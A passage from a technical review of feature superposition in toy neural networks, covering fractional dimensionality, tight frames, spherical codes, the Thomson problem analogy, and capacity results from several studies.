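An average can also hide a mixture, so Elhage and colleagues defined a share for each feature, its fractional dimensionality:

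Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1, and a feature in an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. When they plotted D for every feature of every model, the points gathered at a few fractions. If n vectors of equal length form a tight frame in a d-dimensional subspace and no other vectors enter it, each of them has D = d/n. The fractions therefore suggest particular figures:

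| Figure | Fraction | Features stored if copies fill thirty dimensions | Largest overlap in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 3/4 | 40 | 0 |
| Triangle | 2/3 | 45 | 0 |
| Opposite pair | 1/2 | 60 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 | 75 | 0.309 |
| Square antiprism | 3/8 | 80 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

The first three rows have a largest overlap of zero because vectors within each figure overlap negatively and vectors in different figures are perpendicular. Features the model had not learned formed another cluster at D = 0. Even a model made entirely of antiprisms would leave out 320 of its 400 features.

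Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI independently reproduced the plot of fractions and reported little difficulty. Two of the original authors, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later noted, from what they called a brief investigation, that the figures often come out cleaner when more features compete for the space, especially at high sparsity, and when training runs longer. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that the geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

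### Small figures in perpendicular subspaces

The triangular bipyramid, the Thomson solution for five charges, combines two groups, an equatorial triangle and a pair of poles. The plot has points at D = 2/3 for the triangle and at D = 1/2 for the poles. It has no line at 3/5, the value each vertex would have if all five shared three dimensions equally.

The bipyramid is a tegum product, a polytope built by placing smaller polytopes in mutually perpendicular subspaces. The pentagonal bipyramid is the product of a pentagon and a pair, so it has five features with D = 2/5 and two with D = 1/2, rather than seven with D = 3/7. The octahedron is the product of three pairs, and all six of its features have D = 1/2. The regular tetrahedron and the square antiprism are not tegum products.

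Elhage and colleagues use this to explain how solutions of a three-dimensional problem can appear in thirty dimensions. Many three-dimensional Thomson solutions are products of one- and two-dimensional ones, so they suggest that higher-dimensional solutions may often be products of pieces with up to three dimensions. This suggestion needs qualifying for more than sixty features.

In all these examples the shares add up to the number of dimensions. Fred Zhang, in a comment published with the paper, explained why using leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row contributes to a matrix. Suppose M = WWᵀ has full rank. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Dᵢ is at most the leverage score WᵢᵀM⁻¹Wᵢ, and these scores add up to d over all features. The shares therefore total at most d, with equality when every feature vector is an eigenvector of M, as in a product of tight figures. *Spectral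 Superposition* (2026) proves that equality forces the features into tight frames.

Neither the total nor a single fraction determines which tight figures are present. Ten vectors with D = 2/5 in four dimensions could form two perpendicular pentagons or the Petersen code, the optimal code for ten points, in which every vertex also has D = 4/10. The overlaps between vectors distinguish such cases. Elhage and colleagues drew them for a few models as graphs in which a line joins two features whenever their vectors are not perpendicular. In such a graph, a feature in a pentagon is joined to four others and a feature in the Petersen code to nine.

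Ivanitskiy and colleagues say that in certain cases the weights learned in these experiments resemble an equiangular tight frame. That is true of a single triangle, tetrahedron or pair, but not of a thirty-dimensional set built from such blocks, because the overlaps are strongly negative within each block and zero between blocks.

### Where the Thomson analogy comes from

The analogy with charges on a sphere rests on inputs with a single active feature. Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of active features:

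L = SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + (1 − S)²Sⁿ⁻²L₂ + …

Here Lₖ is the loss summed over every choice of k active features and averaged over their strengths. L₀ penalises only positive biases. As S approaches 1, L₁ becomes the most important term.

Suppose that all stored vectors have length 1 and all biases are zero, and let feature i be active with strength x. Its own output is exactly x. The output for another feature j should be zero but is x·ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). The average of x² is 1/3 when x is uniform between 0 and 1, so

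L₁ = ⅓ Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

This is an energy for points on a sphere, and minimising it pushes close points apart. Unlike the repulsion in Thomson's problem, this repulsion stops at 90° and stays finite when two points coincide.

With 400 features, inputs with only one active feature can be very rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, an average input has twenty active features. Elhage and colleagues point out that L₁ is more relevant than this suggests, because the groups are perpendicular and only features in the same group can interfere with each other. In a model that stores 75 features as fifteen pentagons, with the same 5% rate, when one feature is active there is about a 2% chance that the other 74 are all inactive, but an 81% chance that the other four in its pentagon are.

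### Five features in three dimensions

Up to n = 2d, the analogy fails because any arrangement of unit vectors without acute angles has L₁ = 0. The choice among these arrangements therefore depends on inputs with two active features. For example, five features in three dimensions can form either a triangle and an opposite pair perpendicular to its plane, or two opposite pairs at right angles and a single vector on the third axis.

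Let features i and j be active with strengths a and b, and let their overlap be −c, with c between 0 and 1. The output for feature i is ReLU(a − cb), so its error is a or cb, whichever is smaller. With a and b uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared error is

c²/3 − c³/6.

That is 1/6 for opposite vectors, 1/16 for two vertices of a triangle and zero for perpendicular ones. Inactive features receive only negative interference, so their outputs stay at zero. What remains is to add up the errors over all ordered pairs:

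- Triangle and pair: 6 × 1/16 + 2 × 1/6 = 0.708.
- Two pairs and a lone vector: 4 × 1/6 = 0.667.

The two pairs and the lone vector have the lower loss. Thomson's energy ranks them the other way round.

The vectors can also move from one arrangement to the other with almost no increase in loss. Two vectors of the triangle swing apart until they are opposite each other and at right angles to the third. No angle drops below 90° on the way, so L₁ stays at zero. The two-feature total rises by less than 0.0001 before falling to 0.667, so the equilateral triangle is only barely stable for unit vectors with zero bias.

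### Why pairs last so long

The same formula helps explain the two plateaus. Take one dimension and two features, each active with probability p = 1 − S. Storing them as an opposite pair causes an error only when both are active, and the expected loss is p²/3. Storing one feature exactly and dropping the other, with the dropped feature's bias set to its average value, p/2, gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. The pair has the lower loss when p is below 4/7, which means each feature is inactive more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%.

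For unit vectors with zero bias, triangles and tetrahedra are never the best arrangement when there are more features than the network can store. A triangle stores three features in a plane that could hold four as two pairs. Triangles have milder interference, but at densities where pairs beat lone vectors, this never makes up for the dropped feature. At higher densities, lone vectors beat both. Tetrahedra fail in the same way. As density falls, the best arrangement therefore goes straight from one feature per dimension to two, which matches the plateaus in the average.

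It does not account for the clusters at 2/3 and 3/4. Adjusting the lengths and biases might make triangles and tetrahedra worthwhile in some range of density. Training might also have stopped at these arrangements before reaching the best one. Elhage and colleagues tracked the fractional dimensionalities during one run that ended with every feature in a pair. The values of some features jumped between levels and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly at each jump, slightly the first time and more the second. So features can spend part of training in arrangements that the finished model does not contain. But one run does not show how often a triangle in a finished model is left over from an earlier stage of training.

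### Optimal codes below sixty features, but not above

By Rankin's theorem, the largest possible minimum angle in thirty dimensions is exactly 90° for any number of points from 32 to 60. Ten perpendicular tetrahedra, fifteen triangles and thirty pairs all reach it, as do mixtures of them that store at least 32 features. On the 1/2 plateau, thirty perpendicular pairs are the only optimal code for sixty points. A trained model that stores sixty features this way therefore reaches the best spherical code for that many points in thirty dimensions, even though its pieces are one-dimensional. The same arrangement is the worst possible packing of lines, with coherence 1.

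Above sixty features, copies of the small figures are no longer optimal. One better arrangement uses the half-cube code in five dimensions, which consists of the sixteen cube corners (±1, ±1, ±1, ±1, ±1)/√5 with an even number of minus signs. Each has an overlap of 1/5 with ten others and −3/5 with the remaining five. Six perpendicular copies put 96 features into thirty dimensions with a largest overlap of 0.2. Any 75 of these vectors are better separated than fifteen pentagons, whose largest overlap is 0.309, and any 80 are better separated than ten antiprisms, whose largest overlap is at least 0.26.

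Training minimises the loss rather than the largest overlap, so the loss is the fairer test. The pentagons also do badly on this test when features are very sparse. Two pentagons and the Petersen code both store ten features in four dimensions. In the limit of one active feature, with the best common length and bias for each arrangement, the exact loss is 0.0158 for the pentagons and about 0.0053 for the Petersen code.

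Elhage and colleagues suggest that perpendicular groups may have an advantage because interference from many features at once could be especially harmful. Comparing the pentagons with the Petersen code supports this. For unit vectors with zero bias, counting inputs with up to three active features, the Petersen code has the lower loss at low density, but the pentagons do better once density passes a point somewhere between 5% and 8%. In the Petersen code, every active feature affects all nine others, and six of those effects are positive and can add up. In a pentagon, only two are positive. Trained lengths and biases would shift the crossing point, but the comparison clearly favors small separate figures for moderately sparse features and figures that spread over more dimensions for very sparse ones.

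### Has training found a larger code?

At high enough sparsity, a model should therefore gain from codes that fill four or more dimensions without splitting. One candidate is the 24-cell, a four-dimensional polytope with 24 vertices, each of which has eight neighbours at 60°. When one feature is active at a time, the 24-cell has a loss of about 0.061 for 24 features. Two perpendicular polygons that have up to nine vertices each and drop the remaining features have a loss of at least 0.187.

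No published study of trained toy models appears to report a 24-cell or any other unsplit code that has been proved optimal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists only pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and square antiprisms, and notes that the original classification was tentative. A 24-cell would appear at D = 4/24 = 1/6, but so would any other tight arrangement with six features per dimension, so a plot of fractions alone could not distinguish them.

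One set of results is at least compatible with a five-dimensional code. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) retrained the toy model to compare it with language models. With five hidden dimensions and either 20 or 40 available features, the model stored 16. Their fractional dimensionalities added up to 5.00, with an average of 3.2 features per dimension, and their mean absolute overlap was 0.333. The half-cube code has the same values. Its fractional dimensionalities also add up to 5, each feature has 1/D = 3.2, and the mean absolute overlap is (10 × 1/5 + 5 × 3/5)/15 = 1/3.

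The match is weaker than it looks, because any tight set of sixteen equal-length vectors in five dimensions has the same total and the same 3.2. Only the mean overlap adds information, and a rough estimate for a generic tight set is about 0.32. The paper also reports 1/D values from 2.9 to 4.1 in its five-dimensional models, whereas every feature in a perfect half-cube would have the same value. Nalagatla and colleagues used one random seed and do not name the arrangement or list the individual overlaps.

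Their figures are evidence against a division into small blocks, which would make many overlaps zero. For example, an antiprism and a perpendicular octagon also store sixteen features in five dimensions, but their mean absolute overlap is only about 0.22. The models with five dimensions therefore probably learned a more connected arrangement than the shapes in the 400-feature experiment. With twenty dimensions, the models stored 41 or 46 features very unevenly, with some features taking up almost a whole dimension each and others as little as an eighth of one.

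Searches that directly minimise a repulsion energy do reach symmetric figures in four dimensions. *A Novel Symmetric Four Dimensional Polytope Found Using Optimization Strategies* reports the 16-cell, which is four perpendicular pairs of points, and a previously unknown polytope with 80 vertices. *Uniform electron gases* (2015) looked for uniform solutions with fewer than 50 charges on the four-dimensional sphere's surface and found a 13-point one that had apparently never been described. These searches are easier than training because the number of points is fixed and every point must be used. They are still hard. Even in three dimensions, as *Polyhedra in physics, chemistry and geometry* notes, the number of local minima grows rapidly with the number of charges, which is why researchers use the Thomson problem to test new optimisation methods. A single training run also has to determine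 which features to store, so it could easily miss a large code with a lower loss.

### Which antiprism?

Several criteria besides the Thomson problem favour a square antiprism over a cube, which weakens what looks like the best evidence for the Thomson analogy. These criteria differ only in how far apart the two squares should be. Elhage and colleagues point out that the antiprism is far less famous than the cube, and that chemists know it mainly because it solves the Thomson problem for eight points. At the time, it was the best solution known but had not been proved optimal.

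Eight unit vectors can be arranged in two squares, one at height h and the other, turned by 45 degrees, at height −h. Each vector has an overlap of h² with each of its two neighbours in the same square, and of (1 − h²)/√2 − h² with each of the two nearest vectors in the other square. All its other overlaps are negative over the relevant range of heights.

The smallest angle is largest when the two positive overlaps are equal, which gives h² = 0.261. The zero-bias energy is proportional to the sum of the squares of these overlaps and is lowest at h² = 0.308. Thomson's energy, which counts all seven distances from each vector, is lowest at h² = 0.314. For a tight frame, the squared heights of the eight vectors must add up to 8/3, so h² = 1/3. The next table adds the best antiprism when the common length and bias can also adjust, in the limit of one active feature.

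| Arrangement | h² | Smallest angle | Squared positive overlap per vector | Fractional dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal code | 0.261 | 74.9° | 0.273 | 0.366 |
| Best with adjustable length and bias | 0.268 | 74.4° | 0.268 | 0.368 |
| Best with length 1 and zero bias | 0.308 | 72.0° | 0.255 | 0.374 |
| Thomson solution | 0.314 | 71.7° | 0.256 | 0.374 |
| Tight antiprism | 0.333 | 70.5° | 0.260 | 0.375 |
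| Cube | 0.333 | 70.5° | 0.333 | 0.375 |

With zero bias, the toy model's best antiprism is very close to the Thomson antiprism. Fractional dimensionality is nearly the same for these two and the tight antiprism, and exactly the same for the tight antiprism and the cube. A cluster of points near 3/8 therefore shows little more than that eight features share three dimensions almost evenly. The graph of overlaps rules out the cube, because each vertex of a cube has another directly opposite it.

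Allowing a bias moves the best antiprism most of the way to the optimal code. Its vectors have a length of about 1.16 and the bias is about −0.27, so interference from the nearest neighbours overcomes the bias only when the active feature's strength exceeds roughly 0.73. Smaller overlaps cause errors even less often. The largest overlaps therefore account for more of the loss than they do at zero bias, so reducing them matters more.

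Trained models have negative biases, so when features are very sparse, the antiprism's shape should be closer to the optimal code than to the Thomson solution. Inputs with several active features could also change its height. Elhage and colleagues identify the antiprism but give no heights or angles. A smallest angle near 74° in a trained model would suggest the optimal code, and one near 72° would suggest the Thomson-like energy.

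## A sweep of 3,200 toy models and the tight-frame result

The clusters at 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 came from models with thirty hidden dimensions. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues trained toy models of many widths and found that the features nearly always use up the available dimensions. They also proved that the features must form tight frames when they use up the dimensions completely. The proof is sound, but a tight frame can be a very poor packing.

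### Nearly full capacity at every width

Ivanov and colleagues trained models with 1,024 equally important features, using 32 widths (d) between 16 and 512 dimensions and 50 levels of sparsity between 0 and 0.99. They trained two models with different random seeds for each combination, then added up the fractional dimensionalities of each model's features. The total came close to its maximum, d, across the sweep. They call this capacity saturation.

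### Why full capacity requires tight frames

The proof uses the d × d matrix M = WWᵀ. For a unit vector v, vᵀMv is the sum of the features' squared components along v, so it measures how crowded that direction is. An eigenspace of M is a set of directions that M stretches by the same factor, the eigenvalue λ.

The denominator of Dᵢ, the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over j, equals WᵢᵀMWᵢ. A feature may have components in several eigenspaces. Weight each eigenvalue by the share of the feature's squared length that lies in its eigenspace, and write ⟨λ⟩ and ⟨1/λ⟩ for the weighted averages of λ and 1/λ. Then

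Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²/⟨λ⟩, and the leverage score is ℓᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖²⟨1/λ⟩.

Fred Zhang's bound, Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ, is equivalent to ⟨λ⟩⟨1/λ⟩ ≥ 1, with equality only if all of feature i's weight is on a single eigenvalue. Because the leverage scores sum to at most d, the fractional dimensionalities can sum to d only if each Dᵢ equals ℓᵢ, so each feature must lie in a single eigenspace.

Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular too. For any vector v in the eigenspace with eigenvalue λ, only the features in that eigenspace therefore contribute to Mv. Since Mv = λv, the summed outer products of those features act as λ times the identity on that eigenspace, which is the definition of a tight frame. Each of these features has D = ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ.

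Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle, while heads and tails form an opposite pair perpendicular to it. M has eigenvalue 3/2 on the triangle's plane and 2 on the heads-tails axis, which gives the familiar fractions 2/3 and 1/2.

Eigenspaces do not always separate the individual figures. Thirty mutually perpendicular pairs of unit vectors give M = 2I, so the only eigenspace is the whole space. Fifteen mutually perpendicular pentagons also share a single eigenspace, with eigenvalue 5/2.

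Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, had already proved a slightly finer version of the theorem. They divide the features into as many mutually perpendicular groups as possible, so fifteen pentagons count as fifteen groups, and show that each group is a tight frame. They also prove the converse, that every such arrangement reaches full capacity. A single tight frame can divide the capacity among its features in any proportions, provided that no feature gets more than one dimension and the shares add up to d.

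### Where the fit loosens

Trained models only approach full capacity, so Ivanov and colleagues tested how well the predicted relation D = ‖Wᵢ‖²/λ describes them, using all 3.3 million features in the sweep. The relation held best at low sparsity. At high sparsity, features spread over more of the spectrum and the fitted slopes were further from 1/λ. An appendix explains how total capacity can be nearly full even when some features are spread out. If total capacity is 99% of d, features that fall at least 10% short of their leverage scores can hold at most 10% of the total leverage.

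A feature's shortfall can also be small even when the feature is spread over considerably different eigenvalues. If the largest of those eigenvalues is 1.5 times the smallest, another bound in the appendix limits the shortfall to 4%. A model could therefore reach at least 96% of full capacity even if every feature were spread this widely.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the close fit at low sparsity to stronger interference, which would force features into tighter configurations. At zero sparsity, a simpler explanation is that the best model keeps only a d-dimensional subspace of the inputs, so WᵀW is a projection and WWᵀ is the identity. Capacity is then exactly full whichever subspace it keeps, even though the angles between features can be almost anything.

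### Poor packings that reach full capacity

The simplest example is two identical unit vectors on a line. Each has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so together they use all of the one available dimension. Two opposite vectors give the same values because squaring the overlap removes its sign, even though the opposite pair is the best two-point code and the identical pair is the worst.

The toy model's loss does depend on the sign. With zero bias, the loss term for inputs with one active feature is 0 for the opposite pair and 2/3 for the coincident pair. But coincident features can be the best solution when inputs are dense. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension with no bias. When both features are important and usually active, both weights can settle near 1/√2. If both features are always active, the expected loss is 1/12,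 compared with 1/3 for an opposite pair of unit vectors or for one feature stored alone. So a model can have full capacity and a low loss even when its features are impossible to tell apart.

Four unit vectors in the plane at angles 0°, 90°, θ and θ + 90° form a tight frame for every θ, and each has D = 1/2. At θ = 0° they are two coincident pairs, and at θ = 180° they form a square, which is the optimal code. The smallest angle between them can therefore take any value from 0° to 90° with no change in capacity.

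Full capacity does not even guarantee a low average overlap, because energy is spread evenly within each eigenspace but can be spread unevenly between eigenspaces. Suppose that, of 400 unit vectors in thirty dimensions, 29 each have an axis to themselves and the other 371 all lie along the last axis. The first 29 have D = 1 and the rest have D = 1/371, so the total is exactly 30. The mean squared overlap is about 0.86, compared with 0.031 for a tight frame of 400 unit vectors in thirty dimensions.

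Random directions also come close to full capacity when there are many features per dimension. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors averages 1/d, because a unit vector's d squared components add up to 1 and no direction is favoured. The denominator of D is therefore about 1 + (n − 1)/d, and the expected total is approximately

n/(1 + (n − 1)/d).

| Random unit vectors | Dimensions | Expected total | Share of the maximum |
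|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 20.2 | 67% |
| 400 | 30 | 28.0 | 93% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 15.8 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 342 | 67% |

The 400 random vectors come within 7% of full capacity, although their closest pair typically has an overlap of about 0.7. Multiplying all the vectors by the inverse square root of M closes the remaining gap by turning them into an exact tight frame, but the overlaps stay irregular.

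Random directions would reach only two thirds of the maximum in a model that stores about two features per dimension, so a nearly full total there shows that training has organised the features. In a narrow model that stores most of its 1,024 features, random directions would give almost the same total as trained ones. Models tend to store many features per dimension when inputs are very sparse, so the totals are least informative where the fit to tight frames is also looser.

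### What full capacity does establish

A set of unit vectors that spans the space has full capacity exactly when it is a stationary point of the frame potential, which is the sum of all squared overlaps. *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames* (2014) considers turning one vector Wᵢ slightly towards a perpendicular direction v. To first order, the frame potential changes in proportion to v·MWᵢ. This change is zero for every such v if and only if MWᵢ is a multiple of Wᵢ, which is the condition for full capacity.

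Many of these stationary points, including the stack of 371 vectors and the triangle with a perpendicular pair, are not minima. In the stack, tilting a single vector towards one of the other axes lowers the potential. In the triangle and pair, tilting any one vector alone raises it, but tilting both vectors of the pair slightly towards the same direction in the triangle's plane lowers it. Benedetto and Fickus proved in 2003 that the frame potential has no local minima besides the global ones, which are the tight frames when there are at least as many unit vectors as dimensions. *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (2021) points out that this makes local optimisation a practical way to construct tight frames. Good packings are much harder to find, because a search for them can stop at many inferior local minima. A training process that reduces squared overlaps could therefore easily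 produce tight frames without coming near an optimal code.

Tightness is somewhat useful in itself because it reduces the error of a linear readout. When Wᵀ recovers uncorrelated features of equal variance from unit vectors, the total squared error is proportional to the sum of squared overlaps between distinct features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that a tight frame minimises this error. But identifying which features are active also requires low coherence. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a ReLU readout can identify the active features with high probability, even when their expected number is nearly d/log n. For a tight frame of unit vectors, their guarantee requires a coherence well below 1/log n. This excludes coincident vectors, whose features no readout can tell apart.

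There is one case in which tightness determines every angle up to sign. Take d + 1 vectors of length 1 that form a tight frame in d dimensions. Their overlap matrix G = WᵀW has the eigenvalue (d + 1)/d repeated d times, and the eigenvalue 0 once. Let u be a unit vector with Gu = 0. Then

G = ((d + 1)/d)(I − uuᵀ).

Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so the square of every entry of u must be 1/(d + 1). The overlap between any two different vectors is then 1/d or −1/d. Negating the vectors whose entries in u are negative makes every overlap −1/d, which gives a regular simplex.

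The d + 1 vectors are therefore an optimal packing of lines that meets the Welch bound, but they form a simplex of points only if their signs make them add up to zero. Ivanov and colleagues include this condition in their formal corollary but omit it when introducing the result. The smallest case that fails the condition is two coincident vectors on a line. In the plane, reversing one vector of a triangle keeps the frame tight but cuts the smallest angle from 120° to 60°. The ReLU loss favours the true simplex because it penalises positive overlaps.

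The geometry also depends on the number of vectors in the group. Four equal-length vectors with D = 3/4 that form a tight frame in three dimensions must be a tetrahedron, up to signs, but eight vectors in six dimensions can have D = 3/4 without forming simplices.

### What the classification by symmetry adds

Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that tightness is not enough to distinguish larger figures, such as the cube and the square antiprism, so they use association schemes, which sort pairs of features into classes. In a pentagon, two different vertices are either neighbours or non-neighbours, and each vertex has two partners of each kind. In any scheme, for each class, every feature must have the same number of partners, and the number of ways to connect two features through a third must depend only on the classes involved.

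If the overlap of two features depends only on the pair's class, the eigenspaces of G are built from subspaces that the scheme fixes in advance. The figure then depends on which of these subspaces have a nonzero eigenvalue. In the simplest scheme, all pairs of different features belong to one class, and there are two subspaces, one containing lists of equal numbers and the other containing lists of numbers that sum to zero. The nonzero eigenvalue is on the second subspace for a regular simplex and on the first for a set of coincident vectors. Unlike capacity, the classification can therefore distinguish the best arrangement from the worst.

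It does so by using the overlaps themselves, and describes their pattern without ranking it. Many tight frames also have no suitable scheme. For most values of θ, the four vectors at 0°, 90°, θ and θ + 90° have none, because one pair has an overlap that no other pair shares. Ivanov and colleagues use the method to describe the figures that Elhage and colleagues had found, so it does not count which figures training produces across the sweep.

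They also suggest that tight frames persist during training. In their equations, the eigenspaces of G stop changing when the gradient does not mix them, and sufficiently symmetric tight frames meet this condition if all features are equally sparse. A coincident pair is equally symmetric and also meets the condition. Nor does meeting the condition show that an arrangement is stable, meaning that it would return to its original form after a slight disturbance.

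### A model in which full capacity is optimal

Ivanov and colleagues observe near-saturation and assume exact saturation. Scherlis and colleagues derive exact saturation from the loss, but for a different model. Their network predicts a single number, the sum of vᵢxᵢ² over the features, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It compresses the features into d dimensions, squares each coordinate, adds the squares and applies a bias.

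They assume that the features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment k. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum penalises features of the wrong length, and the second penalises interference. For given lengths, interference depends only on the features' fractional dimensionalities, and raising any of them lowers the loss. The optimum therefore uses all d dimensions, which means the features form tight frames.

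The fourth moment, k, determines whether features share dimensions. If k is at most 3, each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. If k is above 3, features of similar importance share dimensions. Sparsity raises k. If a feature is active with probability p and its strength when active is uniform on an interval centred on zero, then k = 9/(5p), so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6.

When n equally important features share d dimensions, each gets d/n of a dimension, or 0.075 for 400 features in thirty dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity, the ReLU model instead stores about sixty features in opposite pairs and drops the rest. In experiments with six features, Scherlis and colleagues likewise found a large region where the ReLU model's capacities stayed near 1/2, while those in their own model changed smoothly.

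They attribute the difference to the lengths of the vectors. In one large tight frame, a feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. Several small frames can each have their own scale, but the capacities within each frame must add up to a whole number. The quadratic loss already favours lengths that suit one large frame, so splitting it into smaller frames doesn't help. They suggest that the ReLU model does benefit from frames with separate scales.

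The quadratic loss depends only on lengths and squared overlaps, so reversing a vector never changes it. All tight frames of equal-length vectors with the same n and d have the same loss once their common length is optimal. For ten features in four dimensions, these include the Petersen code, two perpendicular pentagons, a simplex with its opposites, and even frames with coincident vectors. The symmetry under reversal requires features to average zero. The toy model's features are never negative, and its ReLU treats positive and negative overlaps differently, so its loss can differ between arrangements that have the same quadratic loss.

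## Ten thousand features, with overlaps close to random

Pentagons and antiprisms are hard to spot in a model that stores thousands of features, so studies of large toy models mostly report averages over all pairs. These averages are a poor measure of packing, because the mean squared overlap can be almost at its theoretical minimum while the two closest features are several times closer than they need to be.

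### Average overlap and worst overlap

For 1,000 unit vectors in 100 dimensions, random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d = 0.0100. Tight frames reach the minimum, (n − d)/(d(n − 1)) = 0.0090, so training can lower the average by 10% at most. The largest overlap has far more room to fall. Among the 499,500 pairs of random vectors, the closest pair typically has an absolute overlap of about 0.46, nearly five times the Welch bound of 0.095.

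For n features in d dimensions, the minimum mean squared overlap is (n − d)/(n − 1) times the random value. This ratio approaches 1 as n becomes much larger than d, but the largest overlap stays much higher for random features than for optimally packed ones, so only the largest overlaps are useful for measuring how well features are packed.

| Unit vectors | Dimensions | Mean squared overlap, random | Lowest possible mean | Largest overlap, random | Lower bound on the largest |
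|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 0.46 | 0.095 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.53 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 350 | 0.0029 | 0.0028 | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.18 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.010 |

The second row uses the orthoplex bound, because 10,000 vectors are too many for an equiangular tight frame in a hundred dimensions.

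No set of 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions reaches 0.095. In one of their proofs, Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the classical condition that, for a real equiangular tight frame, one divided by the coherence must be an odd integer unless n is d + 1 or 2d. Here it would be 10.54. Kerdock codes, a construction from coding theory, come fairly close. They give 33 sets of 64 perpendicular axes in 64 dimensions, and axes from different sets always have an absolute overlap of 1/8. Any 1,000 of these 2,112 vectors fit into 100 dimensions with 36 dimensions left empty, so the best possible coherence is between 0.095 and 0.125.

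This arrangement has a much smaller worst overlap than random vectors, but its mean squared overlap is about 0.015, roughly 1.5 times theirs, because it leaves 36 dimensions unused. A set of vectors can therefore be a far better packing than random directions and still have more interference on average.

### Frequent features and rare ones

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models to explain why wider language models have lower loss. Each input had one active feature on average, with a strength between 0 and 2. The frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, with α ranging from 0 (all features equally common) to 2. Most models had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions. A few had 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions. To make the models store all their features, Liu and colleagues changed the optimiser to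 pull every feature vector towards length 1.

After training, the vector lengths fell into two groups, one just above 1 and one just below. Liu and colleagues call the features with longer vectors, which are mostly the common ones, strongly represented. The number of strongly represented features grew roughly as d²/2 until all the features were in this group, and their mean squared overlap was close to the squared Welch bound for that many vectors.

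The match with the Welch bound is weak evidence of an equiangular arrangement. For d²/2 vectors, the minimum mean squared overlap is only about a fraction 2/d below the random value, or 5% in forty dimensions, so random vectors would also have lain close to the predicted line. The number of strongly represented features isn't evidence of exact equiangular frames either. A frame with the maximum of d(d + 1)/2 vectors has a coherence of 1/√(d + 2), so by the odd-integer condition d + 2 must be the square of an odd number. Between 10 and 100 dimensions, only 23, 47 and 79 meet this condition.

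An appendix contains a better test, the variance of the absolute overlaps, which is zero in an equiangular frame and about 0.36/d for random unit vectors. Most of the trained sets had a clearly lower variance than d²/2 random vectors, especially when the features were about equally common. Training had therefore made the overlaps more even than at initialisation. When frequencies were very uneven, the variance could be higher than for random vectors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the most common features taking more room.

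However, a few overlaps can be very large even when the variance is low. With 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, one coincident pair would change the variance by less than 0.1%. Large overlaps were common among the weakly represented features. Their mean squared overlap was always above 1/d, and in some models it was close to 1, which means that many rare features pointed in nearly the same or opposite directions. In those models the full set of features is a very poor packing, even if the common features are well separated.

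### Weights that look like noise

The analysis is simpler when all features are equally common. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained such models with up to 8,192 features, varying the number of dimensions and the probability p that a feature is active. Their model uses one matrix to compress the input and another to expand it. The product of the two replaces WᵀW. Its diagonal entries describe how strongly each feature reaches its own output, and its off-diagonal entries describe interference.

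In a model with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01. The other entries looked like noise around zero. Smaller models were less regular, particularly when p and d/n were both small, but the irregularities faded as the number of features grew.

Cowsik and colleagues also checked whether a few neighbours cause most of a feature's interference. For each row of the matrix, they divided the sum of the cubed absolute overlaps by the sum of the squared overlaps raised to the power 3/2. The ratio is 1 for a feature in an opposite pair, 0.61 for one in a pentagon, and about 0.018 for 8,192 overlaps drawn from a bell curve. In the trained models, even the highest ratio in any row fell towards zero as the number of features grew, which is direct evidence that the features are not arranged in small separate figures such as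 pairs or pentagons.

If no overlap dominates, the total interference on an output is a sum of many small terms and is close to Gaussian. Its mean can be absorbed into the bias, so the arrangement of the features affects the loss only through the variance of the interference, σ². With the diagonal entries scaled to 1 and strengths between 0 and 1,

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/d − 1).

The first factor is the variance of one input. Each feature has a sum of squared overlaps with all the others, and the second factor is the lowest possible average of that sum over the features. Tight frames of equal-length vectors reach this bound.

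To test the theory, Cowsik and colleagues built such a frame by hand. They took a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular, and kept d of its n columns, chosen at random. Each shortened row, scaled to length 1, served as a feature vector. The overlaps form a fractal pattern that resembles a Persian rug and looks nothing like the trained weights. But after they tuned the scale and the bias, the loss was essentially the same as in the trained models.

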